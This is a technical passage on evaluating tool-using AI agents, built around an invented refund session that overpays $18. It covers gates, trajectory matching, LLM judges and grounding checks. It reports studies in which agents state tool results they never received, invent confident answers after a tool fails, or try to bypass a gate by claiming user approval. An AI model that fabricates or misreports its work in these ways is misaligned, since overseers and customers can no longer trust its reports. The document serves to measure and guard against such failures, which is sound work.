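Agents also often comply with a policy but fail the task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested sixteen models on customer-database tasks, including 165 in which some action was forbidden. The model that most often avoided every forbidden action, in 95.2% of those 165 tasks, ranked 14th overall. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) examined 44 runs that followed a policy change. In 28 of them, the agent attempted nothing that the monitor recognised as forbidden, but it completed the task in only 10 of those 28.

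A single combined score can't distinguish an agent that breaks rules from one that does too little. Counting sessions in four groups is more informative: successful and compliant, successful with a violation, unsuccessful but compliant, and unsuccessful with a violation. A refund agent that refused every request would have perfect compliance, but every session with a valid request would fall into the third group.

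### Why most alarms about rare violations are false

Suppose 0.1% of an agent's replies leak personal data. A detector catches 99% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. In a million replies:

- 1,000 contain a leak, and the detector flags 990 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,990 of them.

Of the 10,980 alarms, only 990 are right, or about 9%. In general, if b is the share of replies with a violation, s is the share of violations that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless replies that it flags, then:

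share of alarms that are right = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

A detector can therefore look excellent on a test with many violations and do badly on live traffic. The following table uses the two false-alarm rates from *Think Before You Act* and assumes that the detector catches 99% of violations:

| Calls with a violation | Alarms that are right, before the repair (f = 11.3%) | After the repair (f = 1.4%) |
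|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 97% |
| 1% | 8% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 7% |

When nine alarms in ten are false, reviewers may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. A second check on each alarm helps. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 91% of the alarms that both raised would be right, and together they would still catch 98% of the leaks. But similar detectors often make the same mistakes, such as taking an order number for a card number. A program that looks the number up in the order database would therefore be a better second check than another model with a similar prompt.

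The missed leaks are even harder to find. In the example, only 10 of the 989,020 replies without an alarm contain a leak, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 of them, on average, to find one. A more practical method is to plant violations and count how many the detector catches. One of the test conversations for AWS's market-data agent includes an invented social security number for this purpose.

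### Scoring afterwards or blocking beforehand

A gate checks a tool call before it runs and can block an unverified refund. An evaluator that runs after the session would find the refund too late to recover the money. AWS offers gates and evaluators as separate features. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) describes Policy, which converts plain-language rules into Cedar, AWS's permissions language, and Evaluations, which scores the agent's behaviour. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* reported on December 1, 2026 that customers could now also use an outside company's security checks to screen the agent's exchanges with its tools.

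A gate has less information than an evaluator because it has to act before the session ends. Its mistakes are also more serious. A false alarm at the gate denies a refund to a customer who is entitled to one, whereas after the session it wastes a reviewer's time. When a fact is missing, the result depends on the rule's wording. If the record contains no identity check, the rule "Block the refund unless the record shows a confirmed identity" stops the refund, but "Block the refund if the record shows a failed identity check" lets it through.

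Yu and colleagues' gate bases its decisions only on tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the user has approved a payment. When it blocks a call, it returns the rule to the agent, which can then try another way. With the gate, the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The agent also made fewer data-changing calls on the airline tasks, 116 instead of 353, but its task success didn't fall.

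The gate did less well on ordinary banking tasks in AgentDojo. It reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, but when there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it. With only 16 tasks, that drop could be due to chance, but at least one cause is clear. The gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or already paid, so it refused to pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

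The refund company could first run a new rule as an evaluator and count the legitimate refunds it would have blocked. If there are few, the rule can become a gate. The company should then log the blocked calls, because every completed refund will comply with the rule even if the agent keeps trying to skip the identity check. A sudden rise in blocked refunds might mean that a new version of the agent tries to skip the check more often, or that the identity service has stopped working.

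## Checking tool selection, arguments and order

The refund call in the kettle session is well formed and breaks no policy rule, so the company has to look more closely at how the agent used its tools. "Did the agent use its tools correctly?" is too broad a question. An agent can choose the right tool and give it the wrong amount, or make all the right calls in the wrong order. It is better to ask five separate questions:

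| Question | Kettle session |
|---|---|
| Did the agent choose suitable tools? | Yes |
| Were the arguments right? | No, it refunded $86 instead of $68 |
| Did the calls come in the right order? | Yes |
| Was a call missing? | No |
| Was a call needless? | Yes, the second order lookup |

Some of these errors are more common than others. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sorted the failures in 523 traces from early 2025. Wrong arguments made up 22% of the failures, wrong tools 18%, missing steps 8% and wrong order 5%. The rest included misunderstood goals and information lost between steps.

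An argument error can be a wrong value or a wrong set of arguments. A check that covers only the names of the arguments would miss every wrong value. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) turned written tool-use tests into speech and studied cases where a model made the right call from the text but not from the recording. Wrong values were the largest class of these failures for all three models analysed, at 40% to 57%, while missing or invalid arguments made up 3% to 15%. Wrong values probably cause a smaller share of errors in written conversations, because names and numbers are easy to mishear in speech.

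An agent may also call a tool when it should simply reply. On another of the spoken tests, the model Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the cases that needed a tool call, but only 43.9% of those that didn't.

### Exact, in-order and any-order matching

The simplest check of tool use is a program that compares the agent's calls with a stored list. Microsoft's Task Navigation Efficiency and ADK's tool_trajectory_avg_score both offer three ways to do this:

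- **Exact match** requires the expected calls in the expected order, with nothing extra.
- **In-order match** requires every expected call in the expected order, but allows other calls in between.
- **Any-order match** requires every expected call, in any order, and also allows extra calls.

ADK recommends exact match when any deviation from the path counts as a failure. Its example for any-order match is an agent that runs five searches on one subject, where the order of the searches doesn't matter.

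Microsoft's evaluator also returns three numbers. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were expected, recall is the share of the expected calls that the agent made, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The kettle session fails an exact match because of the repeated lookup, but passes the other two if they compare only tool names. If the repeated lookup counts as one extra step, four of the five calls were expected, so precision is 0.8. Recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89.

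Here is how the kettle session compares with four other invented sessions, again using only tool names:

| Session | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle session, with a second lookup | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.8 | 1 |
| Refund sent twice | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.8 | 1 |
| Order lookup before the identity check | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| Refund before the identity check | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | 1 |
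| No confirmation sent | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 | 0.75 |

The results show that the agent departed from the list, but not whether the departure mattered. The first two rows have the same results, although a second refund costs far more than a second lookup. The next two rows also have the same results as each other, although the company's policy allows the agent to look up the order first and refunding an unverified customer is a serious violation.

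Like ADK's evaluator, Microsoft's can compare argument values, so either would fail the $86 refund in all three modes if the test case stores $68. However, Microsoft's format stores only one set of arguments for each tool name, so if a customer wants refunds for two orders, the test case can't store a different amount for each call.

Text arguments need a looser comparison than numbers. An agent might give the reason for a refund as "arrived damaged" when the test case has "damaged on arrival". One test that Laskar and colleagues used requires an exact match for tool names and numbers, and scores text by how closely its meaning matches the reference. A similar division would work well for refunds, with order numbers also requiring an exact match.

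### Six tests of a tool's inputs

On live traffic there is no stored amount to compare with. Microsoft's Tool Input Accuracy is an LLM judge that works without one and applies six tests to the arguments of every call. They could apply to the refund agent like this:

| Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | An order number that appears nowhere in the conversation or tool results |
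| Type compliance | An amount given as the word "sixty-eight" |
| Format compliance | A date given as "next Monday" when the tool expects YYYY-MM-DD |
| Required parameters | A refund call with no order number |
| No unexpected parameters | A "priority" argument that the refund tool does not have |
| Value appropriateness | $86 for a kettle that cost $68 |

The kettle refund passes the first five tests, so only the sixth could catch it.

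A program could run the four tests on type, format, required parameters and unexpected parameters by comparing the call with the tool's definition, leaving the LLM judge only the two that need judgment. Splitting the tests this way would also make failures easier to understand, because Tool Input Accuracy gives a single pass or fail for all six.

Strict tests can fail calls that work. The "next Monday" in the table comes from a sample conversation in Microsoft's documentation, where an agent searches for flights to Paris with that date and the tool finds one. But the sample definition of the same tool gives the date format as YYYY-MM-DD, so the call should fail the format test.

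A loose test can miss a serious error. Anthropic's example refund task requires a call to process_refund with an amount of at most 100. This enforces a spending limit, but the $86 refund still passes.

### AgentEval's five-point scale

Tool choice isn't always simply right or wrong. An agent that needs one customer's address could look up that customer or download the whole customer list, and both would work. Guo and colleagues therefore have an LLM judge rate each choice of tool on an anchored scale, meaning one with a written description for every number:

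| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | The best available tool for the subtask |
| 4 | A valid tool, but a better one exists |
| 3 | The right category of tool, but a suboptimal choice |
| 2 | The wrong category, though it may produce something useful |
| 1 | A tool that cannot do the subtask |

The judge, GPT-4o, receives the context, the available tools, the subtask, the agent's choice and five scored examples. It has to explain its reasoning before it gives a score.

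The difference between 3 and 4 is unclear, because a suboptimal tool also has a better alternative. In a check of 987 steps, the judge and human experts agreed least on steps with a score of 3, where Cohen's kappa was 0.69. It was 0.76 for scores of 1 or 2 and 0.87 for scores of 4 or 5. These figures also cover the scales for planning, arguments and other steps, so they don't show that the wording of the tool scale caused the lower agreement. A company that needs a pass or fail result could avoid the problem by asking only whether the tool was suitable for the subtask.

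Guo and colleagues also tested how much information about earlier steps the judge needs. Their system first works out which steps depend on which, then gives the judge the output of the earlier steps that each step relied on. If a step and one of those earlier steps both score badly, the system treats the earlier one as the source of the error. In the kettle session, the confirmation message passes on the amount it received, so the system should trace the error to the refund call.

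Experts had marked 195 steps as failures. The methods compared as follows:

| Method | Failing steps found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the final output only | 41% | 8% |
| 47 handwritten rules | 58% | 5% |
| Judge each step without its dependencies | 67% | 15% |
| Judge each step with its dependencies | 89% | 7% |

The first row was bound to look poor, because a judge that reads only the final output can't flag an earlier step unless the error is still visible at the end. Comparing the last two rows is more informative, since both used the same judge and scales. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are now old models. Most of their work followed a fairly fixed sequence, and the benefit shrank in simulations with more loops and branches.

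In a four-month trial at one organisation, the system raised 23 alarms about new versions of agents. The engineers judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false.

### Four scores from a program

A single pass or fail for the whole sequence hides which part went wrong. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, a study from the software company ServiceNow published in August, use a program that gives four separate scores from 0 to 1:

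tool selection = 1 − (unexpected tools + missing tools) ÷ expected tools, but never below 0

parameter structure = average score of the agent's calls, where each call gets 1, 0.5 or 0

sequence = positions with the expected tool ÷ expected calls

coverage = expected tools that the agent used ÷ expected tools

For parameter structure, a call scores 1 if it has exactly the expected argument names, 0.5 if it has all of them plus extras, and 0 if any are missing or the tool was unexpected. Tool selection and coverage count each tool once, however often the agent calls it.

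In the kettle session, the agent used the four expected tools and no others, so tool selection and coverage are both 1. If its calls had the expected argument names, parameter structure is also 1. For the sequence score, the program compares the calls position by position:

| Position | Expected | Agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify_identity | verify_identity | Yes |
| 2 | get_order | get_order | Yes |
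| 3 | process_refund | get_order | No |
| 4 | send_confirmation | process_refund | No |

Two of the four positions match, so the sequence score is 0.5. The agent's fifth call has no expected call to match.

None of the four scores reveals the wrong amount, because the parameter score compares the arguments' names, not their values. Only the sequence score is below 1, because the harmless second lookup pushed the later calls out of position. If the agent had looked up the order once and sent the refund twice, the first three positions would match and the sequence score would rise to 0.75. An extra call at the end would not lower the score. The sequence score therefore depends heavily on where an extra call occurs, and not on how much harm it does.

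### How closely LLM judges match the program

The program needs a stored list of expected calls. Verma and colleagues wanted to know whether LLM judges could give the same four scores without one. They generated 3,808 records, each with a business request, 8 to 19 available tools and a checked list of two to five expected calls. They also rewrote each request to make it vaguer, which gave easy, medium and hard versions.

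Five models, called generators, planned the tool calls for each request. Six LLM judges then scored the plans 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the four measures, once with the expected calls provided and once without. Removing unusable output left 321,648 such pairs of judgments. The generators planned all their calls in advance and saw no results, so the study doesn't cover agents that change their plans after an error message.

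Verma and colleagues measure the judge's success by its alignment with the program. For each score, alignment is 1 minus the difference between the judge's number and the program's, and they average this over the four measures and all records. An alignment of 100% would mean the judge reproduced the program's scores exactly, including any that were wrong. A judge that gave the kettle session full marks would have an alignment of 87.5% on that session, because it would differ from the program by 0.5 on the sequence and match it on the other three measures.

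Alignment fell from the easy to the hard requests for every combination of generator and judge, and about 1.5 times as fast when the judges had no reference. On hard requests without a reference, Verma and colleagues report that all six judges ended up between 77% and 82%, regardless of their size. They describe this as a ceiling that more capable judges can't overcome. Their detailed results show several exceptions:

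| Generator | Program's average score | Alignment of the six judges | Their average | Average with a default of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

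Only the results for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 lie entirely within the band. Those for Llama-3.3-70B are above it, those for SmolLM3-3B are well below it, and those for Llama-3.1-8B straddle its lower edge. The best and worst judges differed by at most 4.3 points on any one generator's plans, but the judges' results varied a good deal from one generator to another.

### The effect of a default score

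The judges' prompt helps explain this pattern. Under its instructions, scores "should default to 1.0 unless a clear structural violation exists", and judges should not evaluate argument values. A judge that followed these instructions would have to accept the $86 refund.

A judge that gave every plan a 1 would have an alignment equal to the program's average score, shown in the second column of the table. The six judges did no better than this for Llama-3.3-70B, 6.6 points better for GPT-5.4 and 5.1 points better for SmolLM3-3B. The program's averages weight the records slightly differently, so a difference of about a point means little. But much of the judges' apparent success seems to have come from most of the plans being good.

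Verma and colleagues also tried a default of 0.5. Alignment rose by no more than 1 point for Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, but by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B. They conclude that the difficulty of the requests limits capable generators more than the prompt does. The result also suggests that the judges don't simply return the default, since a judge that always gave 0.5 would have an alignment of only 50% on a perfect plan. Still, a default of 1 is a poor choice for a company that wants to find bad refunds. If 95% of an agent's refund calls are right, a judge that approves every call is right 95% of the time but finds none of the bad refunds.

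The judges also agreed with each other more often without a reference, because they fell back on the same default score. On average, two judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time without a reference, compared with 79.1% with one.

### References, prompts and juries

Giving judges a reference improved the alignment of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, two models with downloadable weights, but lowered that of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Most of the loss was in the sequence score, which fell from 80.4% to 64.2% for Gemini.

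The reason is not clear. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges stuck too closely to the reference and marked down sequences that would have worked equally well, but their detailed examples show something different. In one, a request about cheese storage needed three calls, and the plan lacked the third, which calculates shelf life. Gemini gave the plan a score of 1 when it had the reference, and described the sequence as logical. Without the reference, it gave 0.5, citing a repeated call rather than the missing one.

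To test whether the judges used the content of the reference, the researchers swapped it for one from a different record. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. QwQ-32B did about as well with a wrong reference as with none. Verma and colleagues take these results as proof that Gemini anchors to any reference it is given. But if Gemini had compared the plans with the wrong list, it would have found few tools in common, and its alignment should have fallen sharply. The mere presence of a reference may have changed how strictly Gemini scored. The figures with the right reference also differ by about 3 points from the main results for the same generator, so small differences in this test deserve little weight.

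Laskar and colleagues found a related effect with agents that take spoken requests. As judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave consistently higher scores when they were not given the reference. The researchers suggest that a judge with a reference may penalise minor deviations from it even when the tool call is reasonable. A company that tests its agent with references and then monitors live traffic without them should therefore not expect the two sets of scores to be comparable.

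The wording of the prompt made more difference than any other setting. For one combination of judge and generator, a prompt with a rubric for each of the four measures raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. For a second combination, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but the rubric did slightly worse on hard ones. The rubric describes roughly what the program measures, so some gain is to be expected even if the judges became no better at recognising good tool use.

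Two other settings had almost no effect. Turning on QwQ-32B's step-by-step reasoning changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed alignment by at most 0.6 points. These are averages over thousands of records, so individual verdicts could still change from run to run, and the study did not measure how often they did.

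Combining all six judges into a jury did not help either. On hard requests, the jury's alignment was 82.5% with references and 79.5% without, about the same as the best single judge's in each case. A jury corrects mistakes that only a few members make, but these judges tended to make the same mistakes.

### Checking the program against people

Since alignment measures agreement with a program, the program needed checking too. Verma and colleagues had people review its scores on 120 hard records. Each record had one reviewer, who saw the program's four scores and agreed or disagreed with each:

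| Measure | Reviewers agreed with the program |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 92.5% |
| Parameter structure | 82.5% |
| Sequence | 97.5% |
| Coverage | 98.3% |
| All four | 92.7% |

In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over parameters, the plan included an extra argument that the tool accepts but the reference did not contain. For example, if the refund agent added an optional note to its refund call, the program would score that call 0.5, though most people would see nothing wrong with it. Some disagreements over tool selection involved two tools with different names that did the same job.

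The reviewers may have been inclined to agree with the program's score because they saw it before giving their own. Each record had one reviewer, so the study also can't show whether two reviewers would have agreed with each other.

When the researchers replaced the 35 disputed scores with the reviewers' corrections, GPT-OSS-120B became the best-aligned judge, at 79.4%, and QwQ-32B fell from first place to third. This ranking may not be reliable. Changing 35 of 480 scores can lower a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, but the averages of four of the six judges fell by more, Gemini's by 10.2. Some other difference in the calculation must have affected the results.

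### Grading the path or the result

All these comparisons assume that the expected sequence is the right way to do the job. Grading results, which Anthropic prefers, avoids that assumption, and an example in *AgentJudgeBench* supports this preference. A customer wants to know whether a purchase looks unusual. The expected plan checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, and then combines the two results. A model checked the amount first, which makes no difference to the answer, but the program gave it a sequence score of 0.33. QwQ-32B gave it 1, which seems more sensible.

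But the result alone doesn't show whether the identity check came before the refund, or how far a failed attempt got. Anthropic itself recommends partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Giving that credit requires checking the steps. Its sample refund task also lists required tool calls in addition to checking the final state. So the disagreement is mostly about how many of the steps a test should specify in advance.

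The path also shows how much work the agent needed. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) tested 27 recent models on 191 tasks, such as auditing expense claims. On the 43 tasks that required the most reasoning, a test of final answers would have rated GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro equal because each solved 28, but Astra averaged 26.2 calls per task and Kimi averaged 62.4.

Liu and colleagues do not require a single correct sequence of calls. For each task, people wrote a graph of the facts, intermediate results and final states that could contribute to a solution, and a program checks when the agent obtains each one. An agent gets credit for reading the total on a receipt whether it looks at the image, runs text recognition or writes a script. A call counts as effective if it obtains something new from the graph or prepares for a call that does. Otherwise the program labels it redundant,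 a repeat or an error. The program would label the second lookup of the kettle order a repeat.

This approach takes a lot of work. The 191 graphs contain 11,846 items, and building and running the test cost about $12,000. A graph can also leave out useful exploration, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent might sensibly read a blurred receipt twice to be sure of the total, but the second reading would earn no credit.

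The refund company doesn't need a full graph. It can look at each pair of calls and ask whether reversing them would do any harm:

| Order of calls | Harm if reversed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check before refund | Money may go to the wrong person | Require this order |
| Refund before confirmation | The customer may hear about a refund that then fails | Require this order |
| Identity check before order lookup | None, unless the agent reveals the order's details to an unverified customer | Decide with the person responsible for the policy |

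A second lookup only reads data, so the company can count such extra calls without failing the session, but a second call to process_refund for the same item should fail it. Exact matching is still useful when the company updates the agent, because it reveals any change in behaviour, but someone should read the trace before calling the change a fault.

With these rules and a separate check of the refund amount, the kettle session would fail for only one reason, the $18 overpayment.

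## Checking answers and completed tasks

The overpayment in the kettle session shows up in the agent's reply and the company's ledger as well as in the tool calls. Evaluators can compare either the reply or the ledger with what should have happened, but some common methods would still pass the session.

### From exact wording to the end state

An exact-match check passes a reply only if it is identical to the stored answer. Anthropic recommends this check for questions with one objectively correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. Exact matching fails correct replies that are worded differently. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a test question asking for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. A reply that the closest park to Portland "is Acadia National Park" failed because the rule accepted only the park's name.

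When the answer is a number, a program can extract it from the reply and allow a tolerance for rounding, though for a refund the tolerance should be zero. The program also has to extract the right number. The reply "The order came to $86, so I refunded $68 for the kettle" contains two amounts, and a program that takes the first would mark a correct reply as wrong.

Word overlap is looser. ADK's response_match_score uses ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that a reply shares with the stored answer. Suppose the stored answer is "I have refunded $68 for the damaged kettle", and the score is F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as for tool calls:

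| Reply | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have refunded $86 for the damaged kettle." | 7 | 7 ÷ 8 | 7 ÷ 8 | 0.88 |
| "Your money is on its way: $68 for the kettle." | 4 | 4 ÷ 10 | 4 ÷ 8 | 0.44 |

At the 0.8 threshold in ADK's example, the reply with the wrong amount passes and the one with the right amount fails, because ROUGE-1 gives the amount no more weight than a word like "the".

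An LLM judge that compares meanings should grade both replies correctly. ADK's version accepts different phrasing and additional correct details. But a judge given only the stored answer can't verify an additional detail, such as a promise that the money will arrive tomorrow.

With assertions, the judge reads the whole session, so it can also detect that the agent announced a refund it never sent. The result depends on how the assertion is worded. The kettle session could pass "The agent refunded the customer for the kettle" but should fail "The agent refunded exactly $68".

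An end-state check ignores the agent's words and reads the ledger. The next table compares the methods on three invented sessions, assuming that the judges make no mistakes:

| Method | Says $86, sends $86 | Says $68 in other words, sends $68 | Says $68 in the stored words, sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| ROUGE-1, threshold 0.8 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Judge comparing meanings | Fail | Pass | Pass |
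| Assertion: "The agent refunded exactly $68" | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| End state: one refund of $68 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The end-state check catches the overpayment only because the check includes the amount due. The state check in Anthropic's sample refund task requires a ticket marked "resolved" and a refund marked "processed", and the kettle session would meet both conditions. Comparing the ledger with the tool call wouldn't reveal the overpayment either, since both contain $86.

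End-state checks can also fail good work if their designers don't foresee every acceptable result. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examined the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, in which agents operate a desktop computer. A manual audit of every run the scripts had passed found no false passes. But among the failed runs, one annotator found 37 that deserved to pass and another found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one of these runs, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg". In another, the agent added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

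### Correct, grounded and complete

Three properties of a session are easy to confuse. A reply is correct if what it states is true. It is grounded if the material available to the agent, such as tool results and the customer's messages, supports it. The task is complete if the user got what they asked for. The properties can come apart:

| Session | Correct | Grounded | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
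| The refund tool accepts $68 and the agent reports it, but the payment system never posts the money | No | Yes | No |
| The refund goes through, but the tool returns only a timeout, and the agent announces success anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent truthfully explains, after checking the policy, that the deadline for refunds has passed | Yes | Yes | No |

A company that measured only completion would count the refusal in the last row as a failure, although the agent was right to refuse. The company would want to know that the agent had guessed in the timeout session, because its next guess may be wrong.

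The kettle session is harder to classify. The agent correctly said it had sent $86, and the refund tool's result supports this. The customer received $18 more than they asked for and may well consider the task complete. It isn't complete for the company, so the criterion has to specify the amount due.

### Checking a closing message sentence by sentence

To check groundedness, the judge in ADK's hallucinations_v1 compares each sentence of a reply with the agent's instructions, the user's messages, and the tools' definitions, calls and results. It has five labels to choose from: "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory", "disputed" and "not applicable". Suppose the agent's closing message has four sentences:

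| Sentence | Evidence | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry that your kettle arrived damaged." | The customer's message | Supported |
| "The $86 refund for the kettle is done." | process_refund accepted $86, but get_order lists the kettle at $68 | Disputed or supported |
| "I have sent you a confirmation." | Result of send_confirmation | Supported |
| "Have a lovely day!" | None needed | Not applicable |

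The judge could take the second sentence to mean that the kettle's refund should be $86. One tool result supports that figure and another contradicts it, so "disputed" seems the natural label. The message would then score 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and fail at the threshold of 0.8 in ADK's example. The judge could also read the sentence as only reporting a payment, which the refund tool confirms. It would then label the sentence "supported", and the message would score 1.

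Two careful reviewers could disagree for the same reason. They would be more likely to agree if they judged separately whether an $86 refund went through and whether $86 was the right amount for the kettle. The record indicates that the refund went through but that the amount was wrong.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a different service that treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly supported claim as ungrounded. Its example is a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but gives the wrong year. This rule is stricter, but the result doesn't show which part of the sentence was wrong.

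By default, ADK's evaluator checks only the final response. If the agent had told the customer earlier that the kettle cost $86, the evaluator would miss it unless the company had turned on checks of intermediate messages.

### Reporting results that no tool returned

Agents sometimes report a tool's result without running the tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied this in 33,583 traces from 13 models that worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shop tools. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same request, so a program could recompute what an agent should have seen. Gurram's validator uses no language model and passes a session only if it meets four conditions:

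- **Tools:** the agent made every required call, in the right order where the order matters.
- **Parameters:** the calls that ran had the right arguments.
- **State:** the agent made exactly the required changes to the records. This applies only to tasks that change something.
- **Answer:** the reply contains the required values, and the correct tool results support every value in it.

The kettle session would fail on parameters and state, because both the refund call and the ledger contain $86.

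A separate rule marked a trace as fabricated if the agent had received no tool output but still reported a result. The fabrication rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. These are low estimates, since the rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

The rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would fabricate results, because the models are old and the surrounding software caused much of the problem. In 462 of the 469 traces in which a commercial model ran no tool, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface.

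### How the instrument changes the estimate

Gurram also scored the same traces with a simple text match and with a vote among three LLM judges. Both methods compared the agent's reply with a stored reference, but the references only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contains no temperature. The text match could pass a reply that shared just one longer word with the start of the reference.

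In a further experiment, Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task and model, but in one of them the software replaced an argument in the first tool call with a plausible wrong value, such as Manchester for London. The three instruments gave very different results:

| Measurement | Validator | LLM judges | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 34.0% | 71.2% |
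| Accuracy of Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 29.4% | 63.4% |
| Change in error rate after a wrong argument | +22.0 points | +2.5 points | −3.2 points |

With the text match, the wrong argument even seemed to help slightly, because a reply about the wrong city still shares words with the reference. The judges marked most replies wrong in both runs of a pair, so their results changed little. When the altered call ran without an error, the validator measured a rise of 44.7 points. Entering $86 instead of $68 is the same kind of mistake, since the tool accepts it and the agent gets no error message.

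Three annotators who saw only the task descriptions did no better. They labelled 100 traces and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.88), but their majority label differed from the validator's on 18 traces. The recomputed tool results supported the validator on 16 of these and were ambiguous on the other two. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right if none of them has seen what the tools returned.

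The validator has weaknesses too. Gurram developed it while looking at some of the same data, and only one person ruled on the 18 disagreements. It also depends on tools whose results a program can recompute, so it wouldn't work with a live payment system. A company could get part of the benefit by storing each tool result in the trace and comparing the agent's reply with it.

Even a real tool result can lead an agent to invent an answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), four agents completed 2,100 runs with a faulty tool. Depending on the agent, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a specific wrong answer, stated confidently. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned plausible but incomplete data. When the tool denied access, the agents usually reported that they had failed.

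Searching the trace for error messages would miss many of these cases, because six of the eight types of tool failure in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) return the status "ok". The paper gives its judge the tool's declaration, which describes what the tool can provide. Without the declaration, a judge would have to guess whether an agent that declined to give a figure could have obtained it.

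### Planted errors in research work

A research agent's report has no ledger to compare it with, and two good reports on the same question may differ. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by planting errors, so that the researchers know where each one is. They did this in four steps:

1. They drew up a list of error types from earlier studies and compared it with mistakes in real runs.
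2. They chose runs by strong agents and checked that the error they wanted to plant was not already there.
3. A language model rewrote one step or passage to introduce the error and left the rest unchanged.
4. Programs removed faulty pairs, and two annotators checked that only the altered version contained the planted error and that the edit had caused no other major failures. Their kappa was 0.86.

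The result was 140 pairs with reasoning errors, 132 with tool-use errors and 200 with errors in the final report. In the main test, a judge scored the original and the altered version separately and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on tool use, at 54.5%, and on reports, at 47.5%. GPT-OSS-120B did best on reasoning errors, at 45.7%.

These figures are low partly because a judge fails whenever it gives both versions the same score, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that the judge was guessing. Qwen3-32B's score of 0% on reasoning errors suggests that it rarely gave the two versions different scores. Such ties are still a serious weakness for a company, because an evaluator that gives a faulty session the same score as a good one won't raise an alarm.

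The judges also had to notice one altered passage in a long record. When they assessed individual steps or passages, their results improved:

| Judge | Process errors, whole run | Process errors, by step | Report errors, whole report | Report errors, by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Judging the whole record still worked better for some errors, such as a report that drifted off the topic.

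Some errors are harder to find because the judge has to compare a claim with the evidence. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4 caught 90.9% of structural errors in tool use, a small category, but only 37.0% of groundedness errors. Newer judges may do better, since the strongest models tested date from early 2026. The planted errors were deliberately subtle, so an agent's natural mistakes may be easier to spot.

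### Rules and judges compared with experts

Judging whether a whole task succeeded may be easier than finding one altered step. For *AgentRewardBench*, six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by agents that used websites. Lù and colleagues compared the experts' verdicts with the results from the websites' official rules and 12 LLM judges. An evaluator's precision is the share of the runs it passed that the experts also passed. Its recall is the share of the runs the experts passed that it also passed.

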